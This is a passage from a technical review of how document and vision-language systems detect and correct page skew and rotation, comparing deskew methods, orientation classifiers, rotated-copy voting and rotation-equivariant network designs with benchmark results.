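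An upside-down page has the same score as an upright one, because a half turn reverses the order of the rows but leaves the squared differences between neighbours unchanged. So C(α + 180°) = C(α) for every page. Bloomberg, Kopec and Dasari (1995) point out this limit of their own skew measure in *Measuring document image skew and orientation*, and add that it must also be sampled around 90° to catch pages lying on their side. To tell up from down, they count ascenders, the strokes that rise above the body of letters such as b, d and h, and descenders, the strokes that hang below the baseline in letters such as g and p. Text in the Roman alphabet has many more ascenders, so a page that appears to have more descenders is probably upside down.

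Such counts can be very accurate on suitable pages. *Resolution independent skew and orientation detection for document images* (2009) mentions a method by Caprari that made no mistakes on 226 private images, which were mainly text with little skew. Caprari's method takes its counts from projection profiles, which need a nearly level page, so any small tilt has to be corrected first. A receipt printed entirely in capitals and digits has almost no ascenders or descenders to count.

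Pages with several columns cause a different problem. If the lines in each of two columns are 30 pixels apart and one column sits 15 pixels lower, its lines are level with the gaps in the other, and the profile is nearly flat even at the correct angle. Hull describes programs that avoid this by computing profiles within narrow vertical strips. Pictures add black pixels that follow no line of print, so other programs sample small windows and keep only those that look like text. The method suits handwriting only where the lines overlap little, according to *Text Line Segmentation of Historical Documents* (2007).

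Biswas and Talukdar give graphics, tables and handwriting as reasons to look beyond straightening, but they did not try straightening any of them. Tables seem the weakest of the three examples, because a ruled line across the page produces a very tall peak at the correct angle, which should help with straightening.

Perspective distortion need not stop a single rotation from leveling all the lines of print. The lines stay parallel in Nakada and Tanaka's symmetrical trapezoids because, before the page is rotated, a point's new height depends only on its old height. The letters remain distorted after leveling. This fits Nakada and Tanaka's inference that correcting the rotation would be enough, but they did not test it, and their receipts at 0° had not undergone the extra resampling and angle errors that a real correction involves.

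### Small errors and very large ones

*Adaptive Radial Projection on Fourier Magnitude Spectrum for Document Image Skew Estimation* (Pham, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) compares several programs on 1,491 test images tilted by up to 15°. The paper's own method uses the Fourier transform, which breaks an image into regular wave patterns. Evenly spaced lines of print appear in the result as a bright streak at right angles to the print.

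| Method | Average error | Average over the best 80% | Within 0.1° | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 0.07° | 0.04° | 86% | 1.13° |
| LRDE-EPITA-a | 0.14° | 0.06° | 66% | 10.61° |
| FredsDeskew | 10.82° | 0.09° | 54% | 109° |
| PypiDeskew | 16.59° | 0.24° | 20% | 141° |

FredsDeskew was off by less than a tenth of a degree on average over its best 80% of pages. Its errors on the remaining fifth must have averaged about 54° to bring the overall average to 10.82°. Errors of 90° on roughly one page in eight would produce the same overall average. No page in this set was tilted by more than 15°, so the program left the worst fifth far more tilted, on average, than they were when scanned.

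Pham and colleagues' method has an advantage partly because they knew the range of tilts and told it to search only between −15° and 15°. It could therefore never turn a page on its side, whereas the two worst programs evidently returned angles far outside that range. Some methods risk larger errors when the range is wider. The largest error from a method by Koo and colleagues was 9.43° on these pages, but 82.37° when the tilts went up to 44.9°.

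Pham and colleagues also found a safeguard that adds little computation. Ignoring the coarsest wave patterns made their estimate exact more often, but occasionally made it badly wrong. With high-resolution images, 81% of the estimates were within 0.1°, while the average error rose to 0.74°. They therefore estimate the angle both with and without those patterns, and accept the estimate without them only if it is close to the other, within 0.45° at that resolution. This raised the share within 0.1° to 86% and cut the average error to 0.07°. For a vision-language model that can read a page tilted by several degrees, avoiding rare large errors matters much more than correcting the last tenth of a degree.

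### A classifier for quarter turns

Goswami, Ravi and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing Straight*, trained a network to detect how a page has been rotated. They took the vision encoder of Phi-3.5-Vision, a small vision-language model, and added two layers that choose among either four angles 90° apart or twelve angles 30° apart. The network cuts the page into up to 16 crops of 336 by 336 pixels and adds a shrunken copy of the whole page. The encoder turns each of these images into one vector, and the added layers classify the average of the vectors. On a set of 50 forms, using the full set of crops instead of a single image raised accuracy from 60% to 98%.

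They trained the encoder along with the new layers on about 11,000 English documents and 38,000 pages in 11 Indian languages. They tested on other pages: 347 receipts, 500 synthetic English documents, 50 English forms and 966 pages in the Indian languages.

| Classifier | English, 4 angles | Indian languages, 4 angles | English, 12 angles | Indian languages, 12 angles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goswami and colleagues | 96.8% | 92.7% | 98.0% | 96.7% |
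| GPT-4o | 59.6% | 50.6% | 34.0% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.6% | 41.5% | 22.0% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.1% | 40.9% | 24.0% | 22.1% |
| Guessing | 25.0% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 8.3% |

The classifier scored higher when choosing among twelve angles than among four, although twelve should be harder. For English, the two tests used different pages. The twelve-way test used only the 50 forms, and the classifier got one wrong. The four-way test covered the receipts, where it got 2 of 347 wrong, and the synthetic documents, where it got 25 of 500 wrong. Pages rotated by angles between quarter turns may also be easier to classify because rotating them in software leaves blank corners whose size and shape depend on the angle.

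The mistakes came mostly from pages with little text, wide margins or text away from the centre. In many cases, the classifier confused 90° with 270° or upright with upside down, so the "corrected" page would be upside down. Alphabets matter too. A version trained only on English documents reached 77.4% on the Indian languages.

Every tilted page in the test was turned by an exact multiple of 30°. A real page may be tilted by 14°, and the nearest class would then be 0°, so the page would stay tilted. A coarse classifier therefore needs a skew detector alongside it. The skew detector measures small tilts precisely, while the classifier detects whether the page is upside down, which the skew detector can't do.

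### Reading before and after correction

Goswami and colleagues then had models read the upright pages, the rotated pages, and the rotated pages after their classifier corrected them. Tesseract and docTR are conventional optical character recognition (OCR) programs, while Nanonets-OCR-s is a document model built on Qwen2.5-VL. The receipt scores below are the percentage of four fields extracted correctly, so higher is better. The form scores are word-level error scores based on Levenshtein distance, so lower is better. The receipts were spread evenly over four angles and the forms over twelve, so some of the "rotated" pages were upright.

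| Model | Receipts, upright | Receipts, rotated | Receipts, corrected | Forms, upright | Forms, rotated | Forms, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract | 49.1 | 24.1 | 49.0 | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| docTR | 64.5 | 15.6 | 63.1 | 38.4 | 93.5 | 39.9 |
| Nanonets-OCR-s | 72.2 | 64.3 | 72.1 | 99.4 | 99.6 | 99.4 |
| GPT-4o | 36.1 | 29.1 | 35.9 | 38.1 | 79.9 | 38.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8 | 46.6 | 60.7 | 46.5 | 62.8 | 47.2 |
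| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.1 | 69.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 | 53.7 | 33.3 |

docTR scored about a quarter as high on rotated receipts as on upright ones, as expected if it read only the quarter of the receipts that happened to be upright. Gemini 2.5 Flash hardly needed the correction for receipts, because it read sideways and upside-down ones almost as well as upright ones. On the forms, which included angles between quarter turns, its error rose by nearly 19 points without correction. Models that cope with quarter turns can therefore still benefit from correction at other angles, which is consistent with Nakada and Tanaka's results for an earlier Gemini. Nanonets-OCR-s failed on the forms even when they were upright, so its scores there can't show the effect of rotation.

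Correction fell well short for Gemini on the Indian-language pages at twelve angles. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an error of 35.0 on upright pages, 66.4 on rotated pages and 53.7 after correction, so it regained only about 40% of the loss. Gemini 2.5 Pro regained about three quarters. The shortfall has no obvious explanation. Wrong angles can't explain it, because the classifier misjudged only 3.3% of these pages, and even if Flash had failed completely on all of them, its average error would have risen by only about 2 points. Rotating the pages and turning them back can't have ruined them either, because Llama 4 Maverick read the same corrected pages almost as well as the upright ones (47.0 against 46.7).

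Some of the other corrected scores look too good. On the synthetic documents, six of the nine models have the same score for upright and corrected pages, to two decimal places, although the classifier turned 25 of the 500 pages the wrong way. For example, docTR's error was 56.23 on upright pages and 88.03 on the rotated set, a quarter of which was upright, so its error on the turned pages was about 98.6. With 5% of pages still turned after correction, its average error should have been about 58.3, but the published figure is again 56.23. The corrected scores on this set may therefore leave out the classifier's mistakes. The receipt scores are more convincing, because the classifier made only two mistakes there and most models lost a fraction of a point.

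### Four copies and a vote

Photographs have no lines of print to measure, so Niu and colleagues use the vision-language model's own answers. They rotate the picture by a further 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, ask the model for the orientation of each copy separately, subtract the extra rotation from each answer, and take the most common result. The method relies on the stronger models recognising upright and upside-down pictures much better than sideways ones.

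Two hypothetical models are given a picture turned 90° counter-clockwise. Both always recognise upright and upside-down pictures, but the first labels every sideways picture "90°", and the second always confuses 90° with 270°.

| Extra turn | True angle of the copy | First model's answer | First model's vote | Second model's answer | Second model's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 90° | 90° | 90° | 270° | 270° |
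| 90° | 180° | 180° | 90° | 180° | 90° |
| 180° | 270° | 90° | 270° | 90° | 270° |
| 270° | 0° | 0° | 90° | 0° | 90° |

The first model's votes are three to one for the correct angle. The second model's votes are tied, so the result depends on how the program breaks ties. The method therefore tolerates a constant bias towards one direction here, but fails when the model makes a consistent swap. If a model gives the same answer to every picture, each angle gets one vote and the result contains no information.

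GPT-4o's errors are roughly of the first kind, and the vote helped it a lot. On the 50 harder pictures, its accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.88 at 90° and from 0.21 to 0.86 at 270°, while slipping from 0.87 to 0.86 at 0° and from 0.85 to 0.80 at 180°. The new scores are similar because the model receives the same four copies whatever the starting angle. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average rose from about 0.43 to 0.54, but its accuracy on upright pictures fell from 0.95 to 0.54.

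That fall would be serious in practice, because most photographs are already upright. A program that followed Qwen's vote would turn almost half of them the wrong way. Even GPT-4o's vote would wrongly rotate 14% of the upright pictures in this set, although the set consists of unusually hard pictures. The method also requires four calls to the model for each picture, and would require twelve if there were twelve possible angles. Niu and colleagues point out another limitation, which is that the possible angles must be known in advance.

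### Learning to straighten

A network can also learn the correction as part of its main task, as in the spatial transformer networks that Jaderberg and colleagues introduced in 2015. A small network takes the image and outputs a transformation matrix. For each pixel of the new image, a second step uses the matrix to calculate the corresponding point in the original, and a third blends the pixels around that point. Small changes to the matrix change the result smoothly, so training can adjust the small network using the main task's errors, without angle labels. However, nothing forces the network to straighten images consistently, so it may turn a receipt correctly at 20° but not at 70°.

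Kaba and colleagues (2022) added the missing condition. Write c(x) for the estimated transformation of image x and f for the main model. The combined model undoes the estimate first:

$$F(x) = f\big(c(x)^{-1}x\big)$$

If the estimate is equivariant, so that c(gx) = g c(x), then turning the input changes nothing:

$$F(gx) = f\big(c(x)^{-1}g^{-1}\,g\,x\big) = F(x)$$

For example, if the estimate for a receipt is 20°, turning the receipt by another 30° must change the estimate to 50°. In both cases the main model receives the same straightened image. Only the small network c has to satisfy the condition, for instance by using equivariant layers, and f can be any model. When the output should turn with the image, as a position on the page should, a final step applies ρ(c(x)) to the answer.

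The projection profile already meets this condition over a full circle, apart from ties and rounding. It tries every candidate angle and keeps the best-scoring one, so turning the page shifts the best angle by the same amount. Goswami and colleagues' classifier isn't guaranteed to meet the condition, so it can be right about a page at 0° and wrong about the same page at 90°.

Consistency alone doesn't make the image upright. An estimator that is always off by 180° satisfies the condition perfectly and hands every receipt to the main model upside down. If the two networks train together, the main model can learn to read upside-down receipts. A pretrained model that has mostly seen upright images can't adapt in this way. Mondal and colleagues (2023) therefore added a term to the training loss for use with pretrained models. In its simplest form, for training images that are already upright,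 it is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} - \beta \log p(\text{no rotation} \mid x)$$

where p is the probability the estimator gives to leaving the image alone and β sets the weight of this term. It pulls the estimator towards the orientation that the pretrained model knows. Their experiments covered tasks such as classifying images and outlining objects. Reading a table on a tilted page is more demanding, because a residual error of a few degrees that hardly affects the recognition of a dog can pair a label with the wrong amount.

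### Models that correct their own input

Some document systems now correct rotation themselves. MinerU2.5 first predicts the position, type, reading order and rotation of each block from a reduced image of the page, then reads the blocks one by one from the full-size image. Because it predicts rotation as one of only four directions, it can handle a sideways table on an upright page but not the skew from a tilted camera. This may be one reason its successor, MinerU2.5-Pro, lost nearly 11 points on the skewed photographs of Real5-OmniDocBench.

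In olmOCR, the vision-language model reports whether the page is upright and, if it isn't, which quarter turn would fix it. The program then turns the page and has the model read it again. Only flagged pages need a second reading, so this takes much less compute than a four-way vote, but it depends on the model detecting that a page isn't upright.

General models can do something similar with image tools. In 2025, OpenAI presented o3 as able to crop, zoom and rotate images while reasoning. A model with a rotation tool can turn a sideways picture in either direction, look at the result, and turn it by 180° if it is now upside down, so it doesn't need to know whether the picture was originally turned clockwise or counter-clockwise. The stronger models in Niu and colleagues' tests were good at telling upright pictures from upside-down ones, but poor at naming the direction of a sideways turn.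 The model still has to recognise that a sideways picture is not upright, or it won't use the tool, and GPT-5 sometimes failed at this. When Shin and colleagues turned sideways pictures back themselves, GPT-5.1 nearly regained its upright accuracy on one set of questions. A model that chooses its own turns would have to choose as reliably to match that result.

### When correction pays

Processing time is a weak objection to straightening printed pages first. Biswas and Talukdar worried about the time needed for large volumes of documents, and *A Novel Adaptive Deskewing Algorithm for Document Images* describes Fourier methods as computationally heavy. Yet Pham and colleagues' program, using several processor threads, handled nearly 37 small images per second. At that rate, a million pages would take about seven and a half hours. Goswami and colleagues' classifier, which has about 304 million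 parameters, takes half a second per page on an Nvidia H100, a processor for AI work, or about 139 hours for a million pages processed one at a time. Taking a vote among four answers from a large model requires far more computation than either method.

Wrong corrections matter more, and whether they outweigh the right ones depends on how many pages arrive turned. If a program's error rate is the same for upright and turned pages, correction leaves more pages upright only when that rate is lower than the share of pages that arrive turned. For receipts, with 2 errors in 347, correction helps once more than about 0.6% arrive turned. For the Indian-language pages in the four-way test, the threshold is 7.3%. In an office that feeds its scanner carefully, the share of turned pages may well be lower than that.

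The proportion of turned pages varies with the source. *Combined Orientation and Skew Detection Using Geometric Text-Line Modeling* reports that automatic document feeders and faxes produce many pages in the wrong orientation. A program can also lower e by turning a page only when its confidence is high. The gain from correction depends on the system reading the page. docTR loses almost all its accuracy on a turned page, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less than half a point on receipts even when three quarters of them were turned.

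A page with text in several directions has no single correct angle. Suppose a photograph shows two receipts, one tilted 20° clockwise and the other 15° counter-clockwise. Rotating the photograph to straighten the first leaves the second tilted by 35°, which is beyond the range in which Claude 3 Sonnet could extract a name. Similarly, rotating a chart to level the label on its vertical axis puts the rest of the chart on its side. Straightening each block separately solves this if the system finds the blocks correctly, but the system must also keep their original positions, because an axis label is useful only if the model can still match it to its axis.

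## Can robustness be built into the architecture?

Straightening adds a step, and any mistake in that step passes on to the model. Biswas and Talukdar therefore proposed architectures "inherently more robust to document skew", which would read a tilted page directly. They did not describe or test one. Designs that could fit the proposal exist, mostly for classifying images. They handle quarter turns exactly, and some also save computation, but they help much less with the tilts of a few degrees that come from a scanner or a phone.

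### Averaging over rotated copies

The simplest design leaves the model unchanged and runs it on several rotated copies of the image. Let G be the set of rotations by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and let f(x) be the model's output for image x, such as the probability it gives to the answer "77.83". The group average is

$$\bar f(x) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g \in G} f(gx)$$

Turning the image by any rotation h in G leaves this average unchanged:

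$$\bar f(hx) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g \in G} f(ghx) = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{g' \in G} f(g'x) = \bar f(x)$$

The middle step holds because gh runs through all four rotations when g does. If the receipt arrives turned by 90°, for example, its four copies are at 90°, 180°, 270° and 360°, which are the same four images in a different order. The proof requires a set of rotations that stays the same when any rotation in it is applied to the whole set. The tilts −10°, 0° and 10° don't meet this condition, because a further turn of 10° changes them to 0°, 10° and 20°.

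Some outputs, such as the position of the total on the receipt, should rotate with the image. For these, the program rotates each copy's output back before averaging, so it averages g⁻¹f(gx) instead of f(gx).

The method requires one pass through the model for each rotation, as *Equi-Tuning* (2022) notes for its version, so quarter turns take four passes and steps of 10° take 36. For quarter turns, a vision-language model would have to process four copies of the image in parallel and average their probabilities before choosing each token of its answer. Averaging guarantees that the answer is the same at every angle, but not that it is correct. If the model can read only the upright copy, three of the four outputs in the average are poor however the page is turned.

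### Rotating the filters instead

Group convolution, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, rotates parts of the network instead of the image. An ordinary convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image and records at each position how well the pixels match it. Zaheer, Holston and Park (2026), in *REViT*, build on group convolution and describe its first layer, the lifting layer. In slightly simplified notation, for an image with one colour channel, it computes

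$$F(u, g) = \sum_{v} x(v)\, k\big(g^{-1}(v-u)\big)$$

Here x(v) is the value of pixel v, k is the filter, u is a position in the image and g is one of the four rotations. The layer applies each learned filter in four orientations, so it produces four maps per filter, where an ordinary layer produces one.

Suppose a 2 × 2 filter subtracts the lower two pixels from the upper two. Its rotated copies subtract left from right, upper from lower and right from left. On a patch that is white (1) above and black (0) below, the lifting layer's four outputs are (2, 0, −2, 0). After a clockwise quarter turn, the white half is on the right and the outputs are (0, 2, 0, −2), which are the same numbers shifted by one place. The output of an ordinary layer with only the first filter would change from 2 to 0, just as it would if the edge had disappeared.

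The later layers have to combine these maps without losing the pattern. Their filters therefore have weights for each orientation h as well as for each position:

$$F_2(u, g) = \sum_{v}\sum_{h \in G} F(v, h)\, k_2\big(g^{-1}(v-u),\, g^{-1}h\big)$$

The term g⁻¹h is the orientation h measured relative to g. Suppose a filter detects a corner by responding to an edge of orientation 0° on its left and one of 90° below it. Its copy for a clockwise quarter turn responds to an edge of orientation 90° above it and one of 180° on its left. When the page makes that turn, the copy responds as the original did before, so the outputs again move along by one place. This works for any number of layers. After the last layer, a classifier can average over all positions and orientations to get an invariant answer, while a network for a task that depends on orientation can keep the maps separate.

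The extra maps require more computation. With the same number of learned filters, a later layer has four times as many input maps and four times as many output maps, so it needs 16 times the multiplications but only four times the weights. Designers can offset the extra computation by learning fewer filters.

A group-convolution network can handle rotations absent from its training data. *Tilt your Head* (2024) tested networks on rotated handwritten digits after training them only on upright ones. The group-convolution network did better at most angles than the paper's own method, which uses an ordinary classifier's confidence to compensate for rotation.

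### Steerable filters for finer angles

Handling steps of 10° this way would take 36 copies of every filter. Steerable filters avoid most of that cost, because a weighted sum of a few fixed filters gives the filter at any angle. For example, the filter

$$k_0(x, y) = x\, e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2}$$

responds to changes in brightness from left to right, and k₉₀, which has y in place of the first x, responds to changes from top to bottom. Rotating k₀ by θ gives

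$$k_\theta = \cos\theta\; k_0 + \sin\theta\; k_{90}$$

If the two filters output a and b at some point, the filter at 20° would output 0.94a + 0.34b, so the network doesn't need to apply that filter. When the image rotates by θ about that point, the pair (a, b) also rotates by θ, through the same 2 × 2 matrix that rotates a point on the page. Filters with finer detail need more pairs, which rotate by 2θ, 3θ and so on.

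Santomauro and colleagues describe steerable networks as exactly equivariant by construction, but with constraints on the architecture. One constraint is on the activation function, the step between layers that often sets negative numbers to zero. A half turn changes the pair (1, 0) to (−1, 0), and zeroing the negatives then gives (0, 0). Zeroing first leaves (1, 0) unchanged, and the half turn then gives (−1, 0). Because the results differ, the network needs a different activation, such as one that changes only the pair's length, which rotation preserves.

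### What has to change in a vision transformer

Most current vision-language models use transformer encoders, so a robust version needs new patch projection, attention layers and positional encoding. *Vanilla Group Equivariant Vision Transformer* (Fu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) and *Quick ViTs* (Nordström, Edstedt and colleagues, 2025) redesign all three for quarter turns and mirror images.

The patch projection is the easiest part to change, because it only has to rearrange its outputs in a known way when a patch turns. Fu and colleagues do this with a lifting layer whose filters move across the image one patch at a time.

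In the attention layers, a quarter turn rearranges the entries of the query q and the key k in the same way. If ρ is the matrix for that rearrangement, ρᵀρ is the identity matrix, and the attention score stays the same:

$$(\rho q)^{\top}(\rho k) = q^{\top}\rho^{\top}\rho\, k = q^{\top}k$$

The attention between two digits on the receipt is therefore as strong after the turn as before it. This requires the matrices that produce the queries and keys to follow the same rule as the filters in a group convolution, so that each weight depends only on the relative orientation of its input and output.

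Nordström and colleagues turn this restriction into a saving. Let the four outputs of a rotated filter be (a, b, c, d), which a quarter turn changes to (d, a, b, c). The sum a + b + c + d stays the same, while a − b + c − d changes sign. Once the network stores its vectors as combinations like these, an equivariant layer never mixes one type with another, so most of its weight matrix is zero. With mirror images included, a layer on vectors of length C needs four blocks of size C/8 × C/8 and one of C/4 × C/4, which it uses twice:

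$$4\left(\frac{C}{8}\right)^2 + 2\left(\frac{C}{4}\right)^2 = \frac{3}{16}\,C^2$$

An ordinary layer needs C² multiplications, or 5.33 times as many. It also has eight times as many weights.

### Positional encodings that turn with the page

An ordinary positional encoding would undo this, because it marks the top of the grid differently from the side whatever the image shows. One remedy, which Zaheer and colleagues attribute to Romero and Cordonnier, encodes the horizontal and vertical offsets between two patches together with their difference in orientation. The network has to calculate these terms in every attention layer. Zaheer and colleagues instead remove the positional encoding and produce the queries, keys and values with convolutions, whose filters already respond to how neighbouring patches are arranged. REViT's attention compares orientations as well as positions, so with four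 orientations it has 16 times as many pairs to compare over the same area.

Fu and colleagues keep a table of learned vectors but make positions share them. In a square grid of N × N patches, quarter turns move the position in row i and column j through

$$(i, j),\quad (j, N{-}1{-}i),\quad (N{-}1{-}i, N{-}1{-}j),\quad (N{-}1{-}j, i)$$

and all four get the same vector. To make the receipt's 30 × 50 grid square, we would have to pad it to 50 × 50, which raises the number of patches from 1,500 to 2,500. The patch with the total is then at row 43, column 31, and it shares its vector with the patches at (31, 6), (6, 18) and (18, 43).

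This sharing makes the encoding invariant, but it also removes some positional information. Suppose we swap the contents of two patches at opposite points of the grid without rotating them. If each patch vector depends only on its own patch, the transformer receives the same vectors in a different order. Without other positional information, it can't detect the swap.

Nordström and colleagues use a less restrictive rule. The four positions share one set of numbers, arranged differently at each position to match how a quarter turn rearranges the patch vectors. Opposite positions can then have different encodings, and the transformer is still exactly equivariant. This seems the better choice for documents, where a figure's place on the page helps to identify it.

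### Accuracy and computation

Nordström and colleagues trained their networks on ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. They replaced half of each transformer's layers with equivariant ones. The "invariant" networks then convert each patch vector into one that quarter turns and mirroring leave unchanged. The "hybrid" networks continue with ordinary layers and can still use the orientation. None were trained on rotated images. The last column gives the change in accuracy on randomly rotated photographs, presumably at multiples of 90°, since the invariant networks lost no accuracy.

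| Network | Parameters (millions) | Operations per image (billions) | Accuracy, upright | Change when rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-H, ordinary | 632 | 167.8 | 84.6% | −12.6 |
| ViT-H, invariant | 362 | 104.0 | 84.7% | 0.0 |
| ViT-H, hybrid | 356 | 102.3 | 85.0% | −13.4 |
| ViT-L, ordinary | 304 | 61.9 | 84.2% | −13.4 |
| ViT-L, invariant | 176 | 38.5 | 84.0% | 0.0 |
| ViT-L, hybrid | 171 | 37.7 | 84.5% | −13.6 |

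The invariant networks match the ordinary ones on upright photographs with about 38% fewer operations, so robustness to quarter turns requires almost no trade-off here. Speed improves less because the smaller matrices don't fully use a graphics processor. The invariant ViT-H processes 657 images per second, 15% more than the ordinary one's 569. The gap between the reduction in operations and the gain in speed narrows as networks grow.

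The hybrid networks have equivariant layers but lose as much accuracy as ordinary networks when the image is rotated. A single stage that depends on orientation is enough to remove the protection, which matters for any encoder that passes its output to a language model. On upright photographs, the hybrids are slightly more accurate than the invariant networks. Nordström and colleagues say this is because ImageNet photographs are mostly upright, so orientation helps to classify them.

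For a vision-language model, the quality of the patch vectors matters more than classification accuracy, and invariance reduces it a little more. The researchers also trained the networks without labels, using DINOv2, and tested whether a simple classifier could label each part of a scene from the frozen patch vectors. On the ADE20K collection, the invariant ViT-H scored 33.9, the ordinary one 34.7 and the hybrid 35.1. On VOC2012, all three scored within 0.2 points of each other.

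Invariance helps most clearly where images have no natural upright position. The invariant ViT-L beat the ordinary one on most measures for classifying white blood cells. Zaheer and colleagues report that REViT beat earlier group-equivariant networks on rotated digits and on images of tissue. A printed page has an upright position, so these results provide little evidence about whether invariance helps models read one.

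### Adapting CLIP

Training a new encoder is expensive, so Basu, Katdare and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Equivariant Transfer Learning from Pretrained Models*, looked for ways to make an existing one equivariant. For images, they mainly tested CLIP. Its accuracy fell sharply on the ImageNet-V2 and CIFAR-100 datasets when they rotated the images by random multiples of 90°. This happened with all four encoders they tried, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers.

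They compared three ways of combining CLIP's vectors for the four rotated copies. The plain group average improved on unmodified CLIP, but less than they had hoped, probably because the vectors for sideways and upside-down copies were poor. CLIP scores a caption by the dot product of its vector with the image's vector, so averaging the image vectors also averages the scores. Suppose the upright copy of a dog picture scores 0.30 for "dog" and 0.24 for "cat", and the other three copies each score 0.20 for "dog" and 0.23 for "cat". The averages are 0.225 for "dog" and 0.2325 for "cat", so the averaged model chooses "cat" in all four orientations.

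Their second method keeps only the copy with the highest similarity to any caption, in effect using CLIP's confidence to straighten the image. This did better than the average in all the CLIP tests without further training. On rotated CIFAR-100 images, its accuracy came close to CLIP's on the originals.

The third method gives each copy a weight λ, which a small network calculates from CLIP's vector for that copy:

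$$M_G(x) = \frac{\sum_{g} \lambda(gx)\; g^{-1}M(gx)}{\sum_{g} \lambda(gx)}$$

M is the pretrained model. In the example, weights of 0.7 for the upright copy and 0.1 for each of the others would give 0.27 for "dog" and 0.237 for "cat". Turning the image only changes the order of the terms, so the result is still equivariant. After fine-tuning, this method was the best of the three with the convolutional encoders. It was also the best with one of the two transformers, but the second method did better with the other. The main text and the appendix disagree about which transformer favored which method.

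Basu and colleagues give the CLIP accuracies only in charts, so the size of the gains is hard to state precisely. With the transformer ViT-B/32, their CIFAR-100 test took 11.0 seconds with the plain average, 10.3 with the best copy and 16.1 with learned weights. All three methods run the encoder four times per image. Learned canonicalisation adds much less computation. *Equivariant Adaptation of Large Pretrained Models* (2023) made an object-outlining model equivariant to quarter turns with 0.3% more parameters and 7.3% more running time.

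CLIP's task is also easier than document reading, because CLIP needs only one vector for the whole image. To supply a language model, the program would have to move the patch tokens of each rotated copy back to their original places and then average them. The token for a "7" would then be the same at every quarter turn, but its place in the grid would still change when the page is rotated.

### Pixel grids and small tilts

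A network can be exactly equivariant only to rotations by multiples of 90 degrees, because only those move every pixel of a square grid onto another pixel. At other angles, the rotated image has to be blended from neighboring pixels, so equivariance is only approximate. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) points out that these rotations also move the corners of the image out of the frame. In the paper's tests, even a method that straightens images with an equivariant network was not exactly invariant, because the missing corners changed the estimated angle.

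Approximate equivariance may be good enough, and the same paper argues for it. Its method fine-tunes pretrained classifiers to add an adjustable degree of equivariance. The paper reports higher accuracy and smaller errors under rotation on ImageNet than alternative methods achieve. But small errors that are acceptable in classification would matter when a model reads a receipt.

Quarter-turn invariance doesn't help with small tilts. It makes accuracy repeat every 90°, so a model reads a page at 100° only as well as one at 10°. Claude 3 Sonnet extracted names over a range of 50° around upright. If a redesigned version kept that range and were exactly invariant to quarter turns, it would succeed over four such ranges, or 200° in total, and still fail at 40°. Gemini 1.5 Pro already read receipts well at 0° and ±90° and made its errors in between, so quarter-turn invariance would have corrected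 almost none of them. Biswas and Talukdar wanted robustness to skew, which on most scanned pages means small angles. Steerable filters address these angles, but the transformers of Fu, Nordström and their colleagues don't.

### Perspective distortion

Perspective is harder still. Even five values for each of a homography's eight parameters would make 390,625 copies of the page. Such a grid also fails the condition for group averaging, because combining two of its homographies usually gives one that isn't on the grid. Averaging over all homographies doesn't work either, since they can stretch an image without limit and there is no way to give them all equal weight.

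Within a small region of a photographed page, perspective distortion is almost the same as a combination of rotation, stretching and shearing. Steerable filters could handle the rotation in each region, but not the stretching or shearing. Perspective also did little harm to results on the receipts at 0° and ±90°, which suggests that handling rotation alone would already help.

### Telling 6 from 9

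A network that is invariant to half turns can't tell a lone 6 from a lone 9 in most typefaces. Invariance to mirror images, which the networks of Nordström and colleagues also have, similarly makes a lone b indistinguishable from a lone d. Pages are seldom mirrored, so a document encoder would do better without mirror invariance.

Equivariant features can distinguish a 6 from a 9 when there is other text on the page. Suppose a filter for the shape of a 6, applied in four orientations, gives (5, 1, 0, 1) for an upright 6 and (0, 1, 5, 1) for an upright 9. The largest value is 5 for both, but the 9 matches in the third orientation instead of the first. If the letters of "Total" on the same line all match their filters in the first orientation, a digit that matches in the third must be a 9. After a half turn, the letters match in the third orientation and the 9 in the first. They still differ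 by a half turn, and later layers can use that difference because their weights depend on relative orientation.

An equivariant encoder keeps "left of" questions answerable in the same way. When the photograph turns clockwise, the receipt's tokens move from the left of the cup's tokens to above them. The language model therefore still has the information it needs to name the spoon as the object now on the left.

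### The language model after the encoder

Suppose an encoder is exactly equivariant, so that E(gx) = ρ(g)E(x). The whole model gives the same answer for the rotated page only if the remaining parts ignore the change:

$$f\big(a \mid [P(\rho(g)E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big) = f\big(a \mid [P(E(x));\ \mathrm{emb}(q)]\big)$$

An ordinary language model doesn't guarantee this. The tokens for "Total" and "77.83" may be as clear as before, but the language model receives them row by row, so a quarter turn moves them apart in the sequence. If the projector joins the four vectors of a 2 × 2 block end to end, a quarter turn also changes their order, which changes the projector's output in a way that the encoder's design doesn't control.

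Experiments by Qiu and colleagues also suggest that better tokens may not be enough. In these experiments, models' answers about rotated images depended on how the question was worded, although the wording doesn't change the encoder's output.

Averaging the whole model's answers over four rotated copies of the image would restore exact invariance, regardless of how the language model processes them. But the answer to "What is left of the cup?" would then be the same at every quarter turn, which is wrong if "left" refers to the picture. A developer could instead put the tokens in upright order before passing them to the language model. This requires estimating the page's orientation, so it is another form of straightening, applied to tokens instead of pixels.

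No one appears to have published a full vision-language model trained with an equivariant encoder, so there is no direct evidence of how well one would read a rotated page. Size is not the obstacle, since the ViT-H that Nordström and colleagues used as their baseline has 632 million parameters, more than the encoder in the very large model that Lee and colleagues built. But the weights of an existing CLIP or SigLIP encoder aren't shared in the way equivariance requires, so a developer couldn't copy them into an equivariant one and would probably have to repeat much of the pre-training on images and captions.

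## Does training on rotated and skewed images make a model robust?

Biswas and Talukdar also proposed changing the training data instead of the architecture. A developer would digitally tilt many documents, keep the correct text for each one, and include them in pre-training. Biswas and Talukdar expected the model to learn "robust representations that are invariant to skew" and apply them to real tilted pages, so that nobody would need to straighten the pages first. They didn't test this idea or train any model, and their experiment used the published version of LLaVA without further fine-tuning.

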